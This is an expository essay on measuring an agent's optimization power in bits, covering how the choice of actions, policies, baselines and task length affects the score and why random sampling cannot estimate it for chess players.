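# Estimating optimization power when good policies are too rare to sample

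## What optimization power measures

Optimization power measures, in bits, how well an agent has done by its own preferences. The less likely a random choice is to do at least as well as the agent did, the higher the agent's score. If one random choice in four would do at least as well, the agent scores 2 bits, and if only one in a million would, it scores about 20. The agent can be a person, a chess program or a process without a mind, such as natural selection. The idea comes from writing on artificial intelligence, where it offers a way to compare systems that pursue different goals in different domains.

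Optimization power goes back to two blog posts by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10^29 atoms. Almost every arrangement of those atoms isn't a vehicle, and most of those that are would suit a driver less well than the Corolla. The car's designers therefore hit a very small target in a very large space, and Yudkowsky proposed to measure the design process by the target's relative size. This requires a measure on the space of possible outcomes (counting is enough if the space is finite). The target is the set of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, and its relative size is its share of the whole space. The score in bits is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of that share.

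The calculation needs a set of choices or outcomes, a preference ordering that ranks them, the result that the agent achieved, and a *base distribution*, from which the "random" choices come. All the choices that do at least as well as the agent did form the *good set*. The share of the base distribution that lies in the good set is the *tail probability*, p, and

optimization power = log2(1/p) = −log2 p.

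*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which an agent achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so p is 2/8, or 1/4, and the score is 2 bits.

The base distribution represents what would happen if nobody were optimizing. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) described the score as how surprised an observer would be by the result if they assumed no optimizer was at work. The same achievement can therefore receive a different number of bits if the base distribution or the description of the choices changes.

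Optimization power uses rarity rather than the average utility an agent obtains because utilities can't be compared between agents, as Yudkowsky explained in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). A utility is a number that expresses how much an agent values a result. Adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves its preferences unchanged, so two agents' utilities have no common unit. Neither operation changes how the agent ranks its choices, so a score based on ranks can at least be compared between agents that want different things.

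### From outcomes to policies

The outcome of a single game is a poor measure of a player's strength. If a random player would beat some weak opponent in one game out of 1,000, every win over that opponent scores about 10 bits, whether the winner is a beginner or a grandmaster. To tell the two apart, one has to score how they play rather than a single result. Yudkowsky wrote in *Optimization* that where chance affects the outcome, one can rank whole plans by their expected utility and ask how many possible plans would do as well. He cautioned that the ranking depends on the evaluator's probabilities, so it will understate the agent's power if the agent has better ones.

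A pseudonymous contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on the subject, later wrote the measure down for actions. levin (2018), in *A universal score for optimizers*, wanted to be able to say meaningfully that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is better at Go than IBM's Deep Blue was at chess. The proposed "C-score" is

C(u, â) = −log [ n(a : u(a) ≥ u(â)) / n(A) ],

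where A is the set of available actions, u(a) is the utility that action a brings the agent, â is the action that the agent took, and n( ) counts the members of a set. The fraction inside the brackets is the tail probability under a base distribution that gives every action the same weight. With the logarithm taken to base two, the C-score is Yudkowsky's measure, applied to what the agent does.

An "action" in this formula can be a large object, such as a completed Sudoku grid. In chess, the natural action is a *policy*, a rule that fixes a move for every position the agent could face. The utility of a policy is its probability of winning against a specified opponent or mixture of opponents.

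levin also gives the formula a more concrete reading. Imagine that the agent competes with a bot that picks an action at random, and that the bot takes the contest whenever its action is at least as good. An agent with a C-score of C bits loses this contest with probability 2^−C, so a score of 20 bits means roughly one loss in a million. In chess the agent and the bot do not sit down at the same board. Each has a policy, each policy has some probability of beating the stated opponents, and the contest goes to the policy with the higher probability.

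The same post gives an example in which an agent picks a number from 1 to 10, and its utility is the number it picks. If it picks 8, the good set is {8, 9, 10}, p is 3/10, and the score is log2(10/3), or 1.74 bits. If it picks 10, the score is log2(10), or 3.32 bits. This is the highest possible score, because the good set always contains at least the best choice. With n equally likely choices, the maximum is log2 n.

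This game can be scored without sampling, but *plain sampling*, also called naive Monte Carlo, would give the same number. This method draws choices from the base distribution and uses the fraction that fall in the good set as an estimate of p. Of 10,000 random picks, about 3,000 would be 8 or higher. If no draws fall in the good set, they still support a lower bound on the score, since a large good set would probably have produced a hit.

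### Reading the scale

Each additional bit halves the size of the good set. As levin points out, moving from the top 10 per cent of results to the top 1 per cent therefore counts as much as moving from the top 1 per cent to the top 0.1 per cent. Each of these steps adds 3.32 bits.

An agent with no skill, choosing at random, scores 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, on average, provided that utilities vary continuously so that no two choices tie. A random choice then has one chance in two of landing in the top half, one in ten of landing in the top tenth, and so on, so its tail probability is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Half of all random choices score 1 bit or more, and a quarter score 2 bits or more. A single score of one or two bits is therefore not evidence of skill.

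If the agent draws k random choices and keeps the best, the tail probability of that choice is the smallest of k uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The negative natural logarithm of each number follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, like the lifetime of a light bulb that does not age. The smallest number has the largest negative logarithm, so the score of the best draw corresponds to the lifetime of the longest-lasting of k bulbs. If all k are lit at once, the first fails after an average time of 1/k, the next after a further 1/(k−1), and so on until the last fails after a further 1. These times add up to the k-th harmonic number, H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits, so the best of k random draws scores H_k/ln 2 bits on average.

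| Random draws, k | Average score of the best draw (bits) | log2 k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.23 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 7.48 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 | 9.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.76 | 19.93 |

For large k, the average exceeds log2 k by about 0.83 bits. An agent that reliably scores 10.8 bits does about as well as picking the best of 1,000 random choices. A single score of 10.8 bits is weaker evidence of this ability, because the score for the best of 1,000 draws has a standard deviation of about 1.85 bits.

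Ties lower these figures. In the number game, one random pick averages 1.14 bits instead of 1.44, because the good set includes every choice that equals the agent's own, so the bot wins all ties. If every choice were equally good, every choice would score zero. levin lists as a property of the C-score that random play earns the same in any setting, but this is exactly true only when there are no ties. For the best of k draws, the post claims only that the score might be roughly constant under some assumptions. One of these must be that the highest possible score is far above the average. In the number game the highest possible score is 3.32 bits, so the best of ten picks cannot average 4.23.

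### What the score leaves out

The formula log2(1/p) has no term for the work that went into the choice. levin states that the C-score likewise does not depend on how much computation the agent used or whether good choices were easy to find. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that climbing a single hill is easier than finding the highest peak in a range, even if both summits are equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, and that he was only integrating over a measure, not describing the space as it appears to a particular search method. He used random selection as his base case because a problem that is easy for one kind of mind can be hard for another.

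A task can score more bits than another and still be easier. Another reader proposed two tasks, each of which requires an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may be equal. Only the two strings that alternate between 0 and 1 qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Many more strings qualify, so success scores less, even though this task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve. Yudkowsky replied under the same post that the first task seems easy because a person sees the short program at once and does not notice the work of inventing it. The alternating string would indeed be harder to find for someone who could only submit random strings to a tester. His reply is a fair account of what the number means, but it also implies that the number does not track difficulty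 for anyone who can do more than guess.

*How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012) raises a different objection, that the measure records how hard a solution would be to find by chance, not how good it is. Armstrong argued that an AI is not to be feared if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. He also thought it unclear what counted as a "random try". One of his readers considered it a virtue that the measure ignores the size of the gain. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale that ends at 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. On this view, the small gain is due to the problem rather than the agent. Still, a rise in a chess player's winning probability from 90 to 91 per cent may be worth many bits or hardly any, depending on how many policies have winning probabilities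 in between.

Armstrong's readers objected that, if computing resources are free, exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best, always gets the highest score. Armstrong replied that the score belongs to a whole system, including its code, its hardware and the power available to it, and that a system still searching when its time runs out has achieved nothing and scores accordingly. This defence works for a particular machine with a time limit, but it does not give a score to an algorithm in the abstract, because the same exhaustive search would earn one score after ten minutes and another after ten years. A further comment under Armstrong's post points out that, even for a fixed system, the score does not reflect how hard a problem is to compute. Subtraction is trivial, but there is no known efficient method for finding values of the variables that make a logical formula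 true. One can choose instances of the two problems so that a random guess succeeds equally often, and then a pocket calculator earns as many bits as a machine that could solve the second problem at will.

Yudkowsky accounted for effort separately, suggesting in *Optimization* that intelligence is optimization power divided by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this division makes little sense, and Yudkowsky largely agreed. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he compared a mind that obtains 40 bits from a trillion arithmetic operations with one that obtains 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, yet the second mind may well be much better designed. He called the division "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources. It therefore seems best to report the computation an agent used alongside its score rather than combine the two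 into one figure.

### The chess player

Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate the score exactly for most problems of interest. According to *Optimization*, exact measurement is possible only in small, formal domains. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he compared the score to the ideal of revising one's beliefs over all possible hypotheses by the rules of probability. Nobody can do that either, but such an ideal still serves as the standard that practical methods approximate.

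Chess has a very large set of possible policies, but its rules settle which moves are legal and who has won, so that set is not vague in the way the set of all possible cars is. Once the opponents and the base distribution are specified, every policy has a definite probability of winning and every player has a definite score. The remaining difficulty is computing that score. levin considered a player who faces a known distribution of opponents (or simply the random bot) and whose utility is the probability of winning. Plain sampling is useless here because a random policy almost never does as well as a competent player. Can the player's score be measured in some other way, without an unrealistic amount of computation?

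## Fixing the choices, the baseline and the standard

Before estimating a player's score, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a choice, what makes one choice at least as good as another, how long the task lasts and which base distribution supplies the random choices. Any of these decisions can change the score by more bits than the gap between a strong player and a weak one. The evaluator can't detect a bad decision by taking a larger sample, which only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

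### Actions, sequences or policies

Suppose an agent sees how a coin has landed and wins by naming the side that came up. An agent that always wins can get three different scores, depending on what counts as a choice. If the choices are single actions taken after the coin has landed, one of the two is right and the agent scores 1 bit. If they are policies, each of which fixes an answer for heads and an answer for tails, only one of the four always wins and the agent scores 2 bits. If they are answers written down before the toss, neither wins more than half the time. The good set is then empty and the score is infinite, which is a sign that the list of choices leaves out something the agent does (here, looking at the coin).

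levin suggested treating a task with many steps as a choice among sequences of actions. This works for Sudoku, where nothing happens between one entry and the next. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, pointed out in a comment that it works only if the environment is deterministic, and that otherwise one should count policies. In chess, a list of 40 moves written down before the game would probably contain an illegal move soon after the opening.

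Scoring by policies has a drawback too, because the number of policies grows with the number of situations that could arise. If the coin is replaced with a die, an agent that always names the right face scores 2.58 bits by actions but 15.5 bits by policies, because only one of 6^6 = 46,656 policies is right for every face. A single roll tests only one of the policy's six answers, so an evaluator needs either many performances or access to the player itself to score the policy. Positions that never arise don't change the score. A policy's moves in those positions don't affect its result, so they multiply the number of good policies and the total number of policies by the same factor.

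Alex Mennen, another commenter under levin's post, objected that the score depends on how one represents the actions. If several similar actions bring the agent the same utility, merging them into one changes the score. In the number game, with one action for each number from 1 to 10, an agent that picks 8 scores 1.74 bits. If the agent can write the number 10 in ten colours, and each colour counts as a separate action, then 12 of the 19 actions are at least as good as 8, and picking 8 scores 0.66 bits. If the colours belong to the number 1 instead, only 3 of the 19 actions are at least as good as 8, and picking 8 scores 2.66 bits.

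levin accepted this objection and had no solid answer to it. There is a partial one. Merging does no damage if the merged action inherits the combined probability of the actions that went into it. Mennen's objection therefore applies to counting, which gives every listed action the same weight, and not to a score with an explicit base distribution. But somebody still has to choose the weights. A pawn that reaches the last rank in chess can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and the rules make these four different moves. A random player that draws from the list of legal moves will promote the pawn four times as often, relative to any other single move, as one that first picks a piece and a square and only then asks what the pawn becomes. An evaluator can check for this problem by recomputing a small case after merging moves that make no practical difference. If the score changes much,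 it depends on the notation.

### Rank or size of payoff

Mennen's other objection concerns the standard. Suppose one agent can choose among actions with utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1, and picks the one worth 0.9. Another can choose among actions with utilities of 0, 0.1 and 1, and picks the one worth 0.1. Both chose the second best of three actions, so both score log2(3/2), or 0.58 bits, but Mennen thought the first was intuitively the more successful optimizer.

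levin disagreed, replying that the first agent is an equally good optimizer that happened to receive a better payoff. In a deterministic game, any two utility functions that rank the actions in the same order describe the same preferences, so the numbers 0.9 and 0.1 carry no further information. levin noted that this stops being true once chance enters. Mennen answered that incomplete information is the better setting for measuring optimization in any case, since an agent that knew every payoff exactly would have no reason to pick anything but the best. On this view the first agent may have misjudged its options only slightly, while the second must have made a large error to prefer 0.1 to 1.

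Mennen is right that the two errors differ in size, but a score based on ranks can reflect the difference if it ranks policies rather than single actions. Suppose that one agent faces each problem with probability one half, so that it has nine policies, one for each pair of actions. A policy that gets 0.9 in the first problem and 1 in the second has an expected utility of 0.95. Only one policy does better, so it scores log2(9/2), or 2.17 bits. A policy that gets 1 in the first problem and 0.1 in the second has an expected utility of 0.55, which ranks third and scores 1.58 bits. The smaller error now loses fewer bits. The score still uses only the order of the policies, but that order depends on their expected utilities, and so on the size of the payoffs.

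The averaging comes before the ranking, and this order matters. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reverses it, defining the optimization power of an action as the average number of bits over the outcomes it might produce. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 8 and 10, an action that guarantees 8 earns 0.58 bits. An action that yields 10 or 0 with equal probability earns 1.58 bits half the time and none otherwise, an average of 0.79. The gamble scores higher even though its expected utility is 5 rather than 8. An evaluator who averages bits over a player's games will reward reckless play in the same way.

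The same post also tries to build payoff sizes into the score directly, with a variant that measures utilities relative to the worst outcome. The score depends on the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This doesn't help with Mennen's agents. In both cases the two best actions account for all of the utility above the worst, so both agents score zero. The variant is also a poor guide to the agent because outcomes that cannot occur can change the score. According to the post, adding an impossible outcome with a hugely negative utility can make the score arbitrarily low, but the score seems to rise instead. An agent that takes the best of 0, 0.9 and 1 scores 0.93 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises the score to 1.58, which is what the rank-based measure gives.

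One commenter under the post concluded that anyone who wants payoff sizes to count should stop measuring in bits. They could instead report how many standard deviations the agent gained over the baseline, or use a linear scale from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the highest possible utility. For chess, an easier solution is to report the player's probability of winning next to its score in bits.

Even a score based on ranks needs a definite utility, and chess offers more than one. A player who wins 30 per cent of games and draws the rest ranks below one who wins 40 per cent and loses the rest if utility is the probability of winning. If a draw is worth half a point, the first player ranks higher, with an average of 0.65 points against 0.4. The score also depends on the opponents. Against a single deterministic program, a deterministic policy that always plays White either wins every game or wins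 none. All the winning policies then tie, and a grandmaster gets the same number of bits as a beginner who has stumbled on a winning line. If players of clearly different strength share a score, the pool of opponents is too narrow or too weak.

### The length of the task

levin noticed that the score also depends on how long the task goes on. Let the agent play the number game for T rounds, with the sum of its picks as its utility, and suppose it picks 8 every time. The agent never improves, but its score keeps rising.

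The counts follow from how far each pick falls short of 10. An agent that always picks 8 falls short by 2 in every round, or 2T in total, so the good set contains every sequence whose total shortfall is at most 2T. The number of sequences of T non-negative whole numbers that add up to at most 2T equals the number of ways to pick T items out of 3T. This gives 3, 15, 84 and 495 sequences for one to four rounds. For five rounds it gives 3,003, but five of these have a shortfall of 10 in one round, which would mean picking 0. The game does not allow that, so 2,998 remain.

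| Rounds | Sequences at least as good | All sequences | Score (bits) | Bits per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 15 | 100 | 2.74 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 84 | 1,000 | 3.57 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 495 | 10,000 | 4.34 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 2,998 | 100,000 | 5.06 | 1.01 |

A perfect player who picks 10 in a single round scores 3.32 bits. After three rounds, an agent that has never made the best choice has a higher score. levin called this a paradox and suspected it was an artefact of the definition, caused by the way volumes grow with the number of dimensions. After a first look at earlier writing on the subject, levin still saw no good solution, not even an uncomputable one.

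The growth makes sense if we read the score as a measure of surprise. Random players pick 8 or higher three times in ten, but they rarely average 8 over many rounds, so a long run of 8s is stronger evidence than a single 8 that the player isn't choosing at random. The score of an agent that always picks 5, slightly below the average of 5.5, shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by. Because the score depends on the number of rounds, it can't be used to compare tasks of different lengths. Dividing by the number of rounds doesn't fully fix this, since the figure in the last column keeps falling (towards about 0.6 bits in the long run).

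The growth also depends on assuming that a random player makes a fresh choice in every round. If the random player instead chooses one number at the start and repeats it, there are only ten choices. Three of them are at least as good as always picking 8, so the agent scores 1.74 bits however long the game lasts. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the same ambiguity in Deep Blue, whose programmers optimized once, when they built it, while the program had to optimize every game separately. Whether a hundred good games count as one achievement or a hundred depends on whether the base distribution is meant to represent the programmers' one-time optimization or the program's optimization of each game. An evaluator comparing two players should therefore give them the same number of games and report that number with the score.

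### Which random player?

The most obvious baseline for chess is the uniform distribution over policies. Sampling from it means choosing a random legal move for every position, independently of the choices at other positions. Each sample is a fixed policy, unlike a bot that picks new random moves each time it plays. The bot is a single policy with one probability of winning, while the baseline is a distribution over many policies, some of which win more often than others.

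This baseline depends only on the rules of chess, and anyone can reproduce it. But "uniform" is still ambiguous. If a position has about 35 legal moves, a random player might draw from those 35 or from all 4,032 ways to name a starting square and a different square to move to. If an illegal move loses the game, the second kind of player has about one chance in 115 of surviving each turn. Finishing a 40-move game without an illegal move would then score about 274 bits. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made the same point about the universe. If the list of outcomes includes a huge number that break the laws of physics, and the ranking puts them all at the bottom, then any agent looks like a superb optimizer simply because those outcomes never happen. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* similarly complained that the figure seems to reflect mostly the size of the problem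 space. If adding options that no player would ever take raises the score, the baseline gives those options too much weight.

Another possible baseline is a neural network with random weights. The evaluator fixes the network's architecture, draws the weights from a stated distribution (such as the one programmers use to start training) and uses the network to choose moves. These policies are easy to draw and have some regularity, because a network tends to treat similar positions alike, while a uniformly random policy may play unrelated moves in two positions that differ by one pawn. However, the score depends on the architecture and the scale of the weights. If no setting of the weights plays as well as the player under test, the tail probability is zero and the score is infinite because of the network's limits rather than the player's skill. Repeating the measurement with a second architecture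 can help, since a large change would suggest that the first score depended heavily on the network.

A baseline can also contain some skill. Yudkowsky observes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that people tend to measure solutions against what seems obvious to them, which presumes a base level of intelligence. He thought this was one reason people said AI had made no progress. The machines of the time did worse than the obvious solutions, so they scored nothing on this scale, however far they were above random noise. Someone evaluating chess players could deliberately use such a baseline by drawing the random policies from a model of how beginners play. Strong players would be much less rare and easier to sample, but their scores would measure rarity among beginners and would not be comparable with scores against uniformly random play.

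### Programs as the baseline

In reply to the repeated-game paradox, Kosoy proposed a baseline that draws computer programs instead of actions. A coin toss sets each bit, so a program of L bits has probability 2^−L. The programs are written for a prefix-free universal Turing machine, on which no valid program is the beginning of another, so their probabilities add up to no more than 1.

Under this baseline, the score in the repeated game is bounded. However many rounds there are, a short program that picks 9 in every round beats the agent that always picks 8, and the program's probability does not depend on the number of rounds. If the program is 50 bits long, it contributes 2^−50 to the tail probability, so the agent can never score more than 50 bits. With a uniform baseline, the agent would pass 50 bits in fewer than 100 rounds.

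The same reasoning works for any task. If a known program does at least as well as the agent, its length in bits is an upper bound on the agent's score. This is one of the few ways to bound the score without sampling. If the agent is a program, its own length is an upper bound. That bound may be very loose, since a one-megabyte chess engine is 8 million bits long, but a shorter program that plays as well would give a tighter one.

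Nobody can compute the exact score with this baseline, because some programs run for a very long time before they produce a move, others run forever, and no general procedure can tell them apart. Schmidhuber (2002) describes a closely related method, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed to make predictions using program lengths, as optimal but noncomputable. An evaluator can run more programs for longer and add up the weights of those that turn out to be good enough. As this total rises, the upper bound on the score falls. But the evaluator can never be sure that the remaining programs are negligible, so this search never gives a lower bound.

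Schmidhuber also objects that the program-based measure gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. In chess, a short program can contain the rules of the game, a description of the opponents and an instruction to search every possible continuation for the policy that does best against them. The program would take an absurd amount of time to run, but if it fits into 1,000 bytes, no chess player can score more than 8,000 bits. Players who get close to perfect play by very different means may then have almost the same score, because this one program accounts for most of the tail probability of each. Schmidhuber proposed instead a measure based on the fastest way of computing the data.

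Kosoy later took up both program length and computing time in a definition of "goal-directed intelligence". The definition is meant to detect a goal in an agent's behaviour, which is harder than scoring an agent whose goal is known. Any behaviour at all is optimal for someone who values exactly that behaviour, so an observer could call a stone a perfect optimizer of lying still. Kosoy's remedy is to charge for the complexity of the goal. In the simpler version, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of prior beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ with at least the same expected utility satisfies

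K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ0‖ζ) + g.

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the object in brackets. ζ0 is a universal prior, which covers all computable environments and gives more weight to simple ones, and D measures in bits how far the agent's beliefs depart from it. Suppose the shortest program that does as well as the agent takes 5,000 bits, the goal takes 1,000 and the beliefs account for 500. The agent's intelligence is then at least 3,500 bits. A contrived goal that rewards only the agent's own behaviour takes about as many bits to describe as the agent's policy, so g stays near zero.

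Kosoy notes that if the goal and the beliefs are fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power with policies as the outcomes and program complexity as the baseline. The other version of the definition replaces program length with a measure that also counts the time and memory needed to construct the policy and to run it. Times enter as logarithms, so a brute-force search over n bits adds roughly as much as writing the n bits into the program. If each doubling of the time adds one bit, a search through 2^150 positions adds about 150 bits to a program's total, so the exhaustive chess player no longer has a very low total.

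All these quantities depend on the programming language. For Kosoy's measure, changing the language shifts the score by no more than a constant, because a program in one language will run in another with the help of an interpreter. The choice of language can distort Legg and Hutter's (2007) measure more seriously. That measure, which *Universal Intelligence* derived from informal definitions of intelligence, averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to those with short programs. Hibbard (2008) showed that it is biased unless one restricts the choice of universal machine. According to Kosoy, some machines make even the agent with the highest possible score behave stupidly, for instance by repeating one action forever in case any other leads to an inescapable hell. The constant shift in Kosoy's measure is a lesser problem, but it is small only relative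 to very large scores. An interpreter of 10,000 bits would far exceed any difference in score between two chess players.

### Is the baseline the whole problem?

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* claimed that working out the default distribution is "the entire problem, basically". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the baseline must give the taco a lower probability in the desert. But to know how much lower, one must already know what makes some goals harder than others, which is what the measure was supposed to reveal.

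Another commenter, Garrett Baker, objected to using prior beliefs at all. He argued that someone who writes an optimization algorithm knows where it will end up and isn't surprised when it gets there, but the algorithm is still optimizing. Alex Altair, who has worked on definitions of optimization, replied that the measure was always meant to be relative to the belief that no optimizer is present, which the observer doesn't have to hold.

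A further reply illustrates this with a robot that tidies a room. If its builder thinks the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, then the robot is credited with 11 bits when the room is tidy. Learning more about the robot does not reduce this number, and becoming more confident that the room would otherwise stay untidy increases it. Anyone who objects to reasoning about imaginary worlds can instead run a controlled experiment by setting up the same messy room twice and leaving the robot out once.

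Altair's reply answers Baker but not the complaint about tacos, because it specifies which belief the baseline should express but not what probabilities follow from that belief. One can set up a room with no robot and watch what happens, but a chessboard with no player produces no moves. Someone therefore has to choose what replaces the optimizer, such as a uniformly random policy, a random network or a random program.

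For two players of the same game, the choice of baseline can change the gap between them but can't reverse their order. If one has a higher probability of winning than the other against the same opponents, every policy that does at least as well as the stronger player also does at least as well as the weaker one. The stronger player's good set therefore lies inside the weaker player's, so the stronger player scores at least as many bits under any baseline. This doesn't hold for a comparison between AlphaZero at Go and Deep Blue at chess, because their good sets belong to different spaces, and a change of baseline in either game could change which one scores higher.

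A usable specification for chess might therefore take deterministic policies as the choices and define the baseline by drawing a legal move for each position uniformly and independently. It would also name the pool of opponents, fix the number of games with each colour and rank policies by their probability of winning. These settings are partly conventional, but they give every player a definite tail probability to estimate.

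## Why drawing random policies fails in chess

Once the choices, the opponents and the base distribution are fixed, plain sampling can estimate any tail probability p above zero, given enough draws. But the number of draws needed grows in proportion to 1/p, and chess would require far more draws than any computer could make.

### The error of plain sampling

Each draw is a hit with probability p and a miss otherwise, so a single draw has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of N independent draws has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. The square root of that variance is the typical error of the estimate. Dividing it by p gives the relative error:

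relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) for small p.

N draws produce Np hits on average. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) gives the general rule that estimating p with a relative error of δ takes 1/(pδ²) draws, so an error of 10 per cent takes about 100/p draws, or about 100 hits. At that accuracy, a score of 20 bits needs about 100 million draws, and 30 bits about 100 billion.

Because the score is logarithmic in p, a rough estimate of p is enough. A 10 per cent error in p changes the score by only 0.14 bits, and even with just ten hits the typical error is less than half a bit. But getting ten hits still takes 10/p draws on average.

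The estimate is unbiased: its average approaches p as the experiment is repeated. But when p is much smaller than 1/N, nearly every repetition returns zero, and the rare one with a hit returns at least 1/N, which is far too high. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), a paper on testing safety-critical systems, shows that as Np approaches zero, the estimate becomes almost certain to miss p by more than any given percentage below 100%.

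Other sampling methods, such as weighted sampling, try to reduce the number of draws needed. According to *Safe Start* (2026), they usually aim for a number that depends only on the logarithm of p. That logarithm is the score, so the number of draws would rise with the number of bits instead of doubling with every bit.

### What a run of failures proves

If all N draws miss, the evaluator can still put an upper bound on p, the probability that a single draw succeeds. The probability that all N miss is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/N (because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3). So N misses show, at 95 per cent confidence, that p is below about 3/N. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. For example, a surgeon who has seen no complications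 in 100 operations can only rule out a risk above about 3 per cent.

N failures put the score above log2(N/3) bits. A billion failures give a lower bound of 28 bits, and a trillion give 38. Each doubling of the computation adds one bit to the bound. The failures give no upper bound, because they would also be expected if p were any smaller. Since the lower bound depends only on N, a club player and the world champion both get the same 28 bits if no random policy matches either of them in a billion draws.

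A Bayesian calculation can make this bound look like an estimate, but it adds no information about the player beyond the failures themselves. Beck and Zuev describe an analysis that starts by treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After N failures, the expected value of p is 1/(N + 2), or about 30 bits for a billion draws. The starting assumption gives p only a one-in-a-billion chance of being below one in a billion, so it nearly rules out scores above 30 bits before the first game.

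### The 40-move chess model

A simple model gives an idea of how small p might be in chess. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30 and the length of a typical game at about 40 moves. The *40-move chess model* uses the slightly higher figure of 35 legal moves. It assumes that the player moves 40 times, that 3 of the 35 moves hold the position each time, and that any other move loses the game. A random player then holds with probability

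(3/35)^40 ≈ 2 × 10^−43,

which is about 142 bits, or 3.54 bits per move. Measuring this to within 10 per cent would take about 5 × 10^44 policies. A computer that tested a billion policies a second would need about 10^28 years.

A harsher version allows only one sound move in each position. The probability is then (1/35)^40, or about 205 bits. Both figures rest on modelling assumptions and neither is a measurement. Chess has not been solved, so in most positions nobody knows for certain which moves hold. Changing the assumptions moves the score a long way:

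| Sound moves | Legal moves | Length of game | Score (bits) | Policies needed for 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 | 40 | 142 | 5 × 10^44 |
| 1 | 35 | 40 | 205 | 6 × 10^63 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 133 | 10^42 |
| 10 | 35 | 40 | 72 | 6 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 35 | 60 | 213 | 10^66 |

Even with ten sound moves in every position, finding a good policy by drawing a billion a second would take about 18 million years. The number of sound moves also varies between positions. A player may have only one way to answer a check and twenty ways to continue in a quiet position. If 20 of the 40 positions have one sound move and the other 20 have five, the average is still three, but the score rises from 142 to 159 bits, because the positions with one sound move raise the score more than those with five lower it.

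The model also assumes an opponent that punishes every mistake. Weaker opponents miss some mistakes, so more moves are sound in practice and the score is lower. Shannon played a few games against a program that moved at random and generally checkmated it in four or five moves. In a footnote, he put the probability that random play would beat Mikhail Botvinnik, then world champion, at around 10^−75, or 249 bits. That is roughly the probability of randomly picking the only good move out of 30, 51 times in a row. Shannon did not say how he got this figure, which is for winning rather than just avoiding a loss.

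A faster computer helps little, because each extra move multiplies the required number of policies by almost 12. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* generalizes this result. If p falls exponentially as a task gets longer, a number of draws that grows only as a power of the length will eventually be too small.

### Drawing a policy one move at a time

Shannon considered a machine that would look up its moves in a "dictionary" with an entry for every possible position. Such a dictionary is a policy in the sense used here. He rejected the design because he estimated there were about 10^43 positions. A later estimate puts the number of legal positions at about 4.8 × 10^44, so no computer could write out even one random policy in full.

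The evaluator doesn't have to draw a whole policy in advance. The base distribution draws the move for each position independently, so the evaluator can draw a move when a position first arises and record it in case the position comes up again. A single game takes about 40 draws. The evaluator can also avoid keeping a record by using a fixed scrambling function to compute each move from the position and a seed number, since the same seed always gives the same policy.

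The accuracy of plain sampling depends only on the target's share of the space, so sampling fails in chess because good policies are such a small share, not because there are so many policies. Beck and Zuev point out that the number of dimensions and the shape of the target do not affect its accuracy.

The estimate of 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions itself came from plain sampling, as Tromp (2025) describes in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*. He constructed a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 arrangements that contains every legal position, drew 2 million of them at random and, with helpers, determined whether each could arise in a real game. About 5.5 per cent could, which gave more than 100,000 hits. For that many hits, the formula above gives a relative error of about 0.3 per cent. Tromp's margin at 95 per cent confidence is just under 0.6 per cent, about twice that.

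The method worked because the initial set was small enough for a sample to include legal positions. Peter Österlund, who wrote the software that tested the positions, explained that if the initial set had 10^76 members, the legal share would be about 5 × 10^−32. A sample small enough to fit in a computer would then almost certainly contain no legal positions. To apply the method to chess policies, an evaluator would need a smaller set that provably contains every good policy, and would need to know exactly what share of the base distribution that set covers.

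### One opponent or a field

A policy that always plays White against one deterministic program repeats the same game every time, so only its moves in about 40 positions matter. It makes no difference whether the evaluator draws those moves before the game or during it. The share of policies that hold therefore equals a random player's chance of holding, which is (3/35)^40 in the model. (The two can differ slightly if a position recurs during the game, because the random player may then choose a new move while the policy must repeat its old one.)

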